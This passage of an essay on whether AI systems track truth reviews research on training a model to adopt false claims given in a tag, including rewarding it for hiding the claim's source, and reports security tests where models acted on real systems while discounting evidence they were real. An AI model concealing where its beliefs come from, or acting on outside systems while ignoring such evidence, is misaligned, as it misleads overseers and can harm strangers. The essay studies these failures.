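Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to adopt any claim that appeared in a special tag. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag, and then tested it with tagged claims it had never seen. On simple questions, the original model treated the claim as its own knowledge, without mentioning the tag, in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

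They used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but in the trained model they were about as rare for a tagged falsehood as for a true statement. The trained model was still easier to talk out of a claim than a model trained only on documents about that claim, though it kept more of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

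A tag carries no evidence, so after this training, whether the model internally treated a claim as true depended less on whether there was any reason to accept it. In some versions, the researchers also rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. They warn that this may have taught it to hide the source of a claim without changing how firmly it held the claim. Their models had at most 27 billion parameters, and they expect implantation to become harder in more capable models. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that it worked as well or better in larger models, within the range of sizes they tested. Neither result settles how a frontier model of late 2026 would respond.

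### Responding to text and responding to the world

As a model in these experiments learned the false baking temperature for cakes in place of the correct 350°F, its predictions of the new documents improved, just as they would have if the documents had been true. Training made the model more accurate by the measure of successful prediction, which Stafiniak allows, but less accurate about baking, and nothing in the training process detected the difference. His claim that training responds strongly to accuracy is right about text, but it applies to the world only to the extent that the text is reliable or the rewards depend on real results.

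False testimony misleads people too. Someone who had read only these documents would also set the oven to 450°F, but would discover the mistake when the cake burned. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can give a model similar feedback, and researchers could use it for a sharper test. They could implant a false claim about what a programming function returns, then train the model on problems where any program that relies on the claim fails. If the model then also answered written questions about the function correctly, the failures would have corrected its representation. If only its programs improved, it would have learned to work around the error while keeping the false claim.

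## What deployed systems show

A deployed model can also get feedback from outside the text. A coding agent runs its program and reads the error message, a forecasting agent searches the news, and a mathematical agent can submit its proof to software that rejects any faulty step. Such systems can work for hours on one problem. The problems they solve are harder and more varied than any in the what-if tests, but researchers have far less control over the conditions.

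### Proofs of open problems

A model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody had found. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. For 42% there is a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

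One of the 372 was the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns colouring the points of a network under rules that each link two points, so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. The conjecture is that it can be extremely hard to distinguish networks where nearly all the rules can hold at once from networks where hardly any can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the problem as hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody can solve quickly.

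The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, read the paper the night it came out. Her husband quotes her text messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Proofs in this area usually encode a small piece of information as a long string of bits, so that a few spot checks reveal whether the string is a proper encoding. Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, rather than using either of two familiar encodings, the long code and the short code.

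She knows the literature well enough that she would have noticed if the code were already in it. But this was her first impression, and she also complained that the paper cited earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. Aaronson added that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. The Lean certificate establishes that the argument is valid, but it doesn't measure how much the new code differs from older ones.

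The second case is easier to trace to its parts. In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis set out to show that on random inputs, quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers. They reduced this to a conjecture about polynomials. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates it with a formula for four bits, each 0 or 1:

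f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping the fourth bit always changes f by 0.5, while flipping the first changes it by 0.2 only when the second bit is 1. The fourth bit therefore has by far the most influence. According to the conjecture, every polynomial of this kind that varies appreciably has at least one fairly influential bit, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one by repeatedly finding and reading an influential bit until the remaining bits hardly matter.

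Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model, and on the third day the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI credits earlier ideas by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, by David Reimer and by others. Four Stanford researchers, who had settled a special case of the quantum question in August, told the company that the proof draws on and extends several lines of work, all "brought together in a rather magical way". The ideas it needed were therefore largely available already, and Aaronson (2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*) thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some years.

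Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a prediction by Scientific American that mathematicians will need months to decide whether the October proofs contain important new ideas or are mostly "mash-ups of existing techniques". The answer matters a great deal to mathematics but less to whether a system's representations are counterfactually rich, because even a mash-up is a new combination. To join results from two fields, a system has to recognise that something proved in one setting applies in another, and it could not get that from a stored question and answer if nobody had solved the problem before.

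Some results also went against expert opinion. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable source of answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could, though most specialists expected the opposite. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier batch of results from OpenAI, included a disproof of a longstanding conjecture by Alain Connes. Training on text biases a model toward what people write, so results like these are evidence that the systems can follow an argument even when it contradicts the prevailing view.

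Judged by their output, the systems reach step 3 on the richness scale, which is recombination in new cases. The proofs are much weaker evidence about what inside the systems did the recombining.

### Internal states, written reasoning or search

The October results don't fit well with the possibility that the system tries an enormous number of proofs and a checker throws out the failures. OpenAI told reporters that a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, whereas its earlier work on the Navier-Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, took 10,000 agents. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate that this is very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. They also note that the release's strongest result about prime numbers did not come from the standard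 procedure, so it probably took far more computation.

Formal checking also seems to have come late. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that, for the batch of ten advances, the model found the solutions, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model wrote the formal versions afterwards. More than half of the October problems came without a complete Lean certificate, so those answers cannot have been selected because Lean accepted them.

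Even a system that constantly consults a checker needs good proposals. If a proof takes 200 steps and each step has ten permissible moves, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences. A checker that confirms each move is valid doesn't show which moves lead toward the theorem. Something has to choose the promising moves, and the main candidate is the language model.

Models must also do much of their reasoning in writing, at least if they are standard transformers. A result computed in the thirtieth layer is available to later layers at later positions in the text, but the fifth layer can read it only if the model writes it down. A chain of dependent steps longer than the stack of layers therefore has to pass through the text. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised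 Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Most of a proof that long presumably sat in files while the models worked on small parts of it.

But the model's activations produce each new token, so a long proof is a series of short internal computations linked by writing. The edits to Claude's internal states showed that such computations can use one concept in many ways. The mathematical systems plausibly rely on the same ability, but nobody can infer this from the finished proofs.

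Outsiders have little else to go on, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. By contrast, for a study of the much older o3-mini-high, OpenAI gave the research group Epoch AI 29 complete reasoning traces, which 14 mathematicians read. Complete traces from the newer model would show how often it abandoned an approach and what prompted it to, though they would still leave out influences it did not write down.

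Less is public about PSI's system. Aaronson writes that he does not know how much the model contributed and how much came from the company's "harness", the program that directs the model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites PSI's project notes. According to the notes, AI generated the mathematical statements, the first draft and the formal proof, and David Turturean, who built the system, reviewed the paper. If the notes are accurate, people made no large hidden contribution during the writing, but the report doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

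### Forecasting events that have not happened

A forecaster has to gather evidence, weigh it and commit to a probability. When the question is about next month, a model cannot have memorised the answer or find it by searching, because no text contains it yet. In tests on past events, researchers can never fully exclude memorisation, since some trace of the outcome may have entered the training data. Even on questions about the future, a model can use weaker shortcuts, such as relying on how often similar events happened before, which is a sound method, or copying the price from a betting market on the same event, which relies on other people's judgment.

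The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of ten professionals. It scores the bots on each question by, in essence,

100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals),

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If an event occurs after the professionals gave it 61% and the bots 50%, the bots score about −20. Overconfidence is costly under this rule. If both teams had given the event 61%, the score would have been zero, but bots that had given it 5% would have scored −250.

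*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Their average was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. On the scale of the earlier example, the summer 2026 score is the difference between 61% and 60.8%, and it is well within the range of chance (p = 0.935). Scores did not rise steadily over the whole period, since the bots had scored −8.9 at the end of 2024 before falling further behind. The questions change every season, so differences in difficulty may explain part of each change.

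The near tie applies only to a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and in the individual ranking four professionals finished ahead of every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similarly close result on another test, ForecastBench, where AI agents have become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

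This is the best evidence from deployed systems that AI agents weigh evidence in an accuracy-responsive way. Unlike a mathematical agent, a forecasting agent has no checker to reject a bad answer before it counts, so its estimate has to be good when submitted. But one forecast per question shows only how the agent weighed the evidence at that moment. To see whether it maintains an accurate picture, researchers would need a series of forecasts on the same question as news arrived, including news that looked important but wasn't.

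The result also reflects the whole system, not the model alone. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually a frontier model inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to create sub-agents. Developers had time to improve both the models and the scaffolds between 2025 and 2026, and the scores do not show how much each contributed.

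### Evidence that made too little difference

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about security tests in which its models had reached real systems. Their instructions had given the models the impression that everything around them was simulated, and they discounted evidence that it was real. Instructions are usually right, but a good reasoner would have stopped trusting them on this point once its observations indicated otherwise.

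The models' estimate that they were probably in a simulation may have been less unreasonable than their conduct. Suppose 99 in 100 such tests really are simulations, and a model then sees something 20 times more likely in a real system than in a simulated one. The chance that the system is real rises from 1% to about 17%. "Probably a simulation" would still be correct, but a 17% chance of harming strangers is a compelling reason to stop and check. In Friedman and Duede's terms, the models may have accepted the simulation for the purposes of the task, whatever they believed about it. Either way, the evidence did not lead them to stop and check, even though a mistake affected outsiders.

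The other failure is less dramatic and probably more common. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

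A model that relies on its first attempt is failing to look for errors, but one that prefers its own work to something better has a worse problem, because looking might not help. It may favour text that resembles what it would have written, largely regardless of quality. These findings seem to conflict with the proofs, but the tasks differ. Software can check whether a proof is valid, but it can't determine whether a research report has picked out the right finding, so the model has to rely on its own judgment for the report.

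Mathematical systems make mistakes too. Within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems to solve these 372. The most useful figure for judging accuracy-responsiveness would be how often the model admitted failure, rather than presenting a false proof, when an attempt was unsuccessful.

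### Dividing the credit

Records like these cover a wider and more realistic range of problems than laboratory experiments do. The problems span most of mathematics and much of world affairs, and nobody designed them to suit a language model. But many factors vary at once. Researchers who study a small transformer can replace one internal state and leave the rest alone, whereas one season of forecasting differs from the previous one in its models, scaffolds and questions. Inferring a system's internal representations from its performance is risky, because in the taxi experiments the model that found the best routes had hardly any map that researchers could decode.

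We also cannot isolate a model's contribution by subtracting that of its tools. Suppose a model solves two of 100 problems by itself and nine with a proof checker. The checker solves none alone, so the seven extra solutions depend on both, and there is no fact about how many are due to each.

Credit for richness goes mostly to the model. A proof checker rejects combinations but never proposes any, so it cannot be the source of a new code or an unexpected link between two fields. The model's written notes help it much as paper helps a mathematician. Credit for responsiveness belongs largely to the system, because the checker supplies information about errors that the model may lack. The model contributes the ability to turn an error message into the right repair. Stafiniak and Claude divide the credit the same way in their verdict on deployed systems.

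In forecasting, more of the responsiveness comes from the model, because search tools supply evidence but the model has to weigh it. For the same reason, the security incidents were mostly the model's failure, since it had the evidence and discounted it. The habit of relying on first attempts looks easier to fix from outside, because a scaffold can require several. But someone then has to choose among them, and a model that ranks its own work above better work by people is poorly suited to that task.
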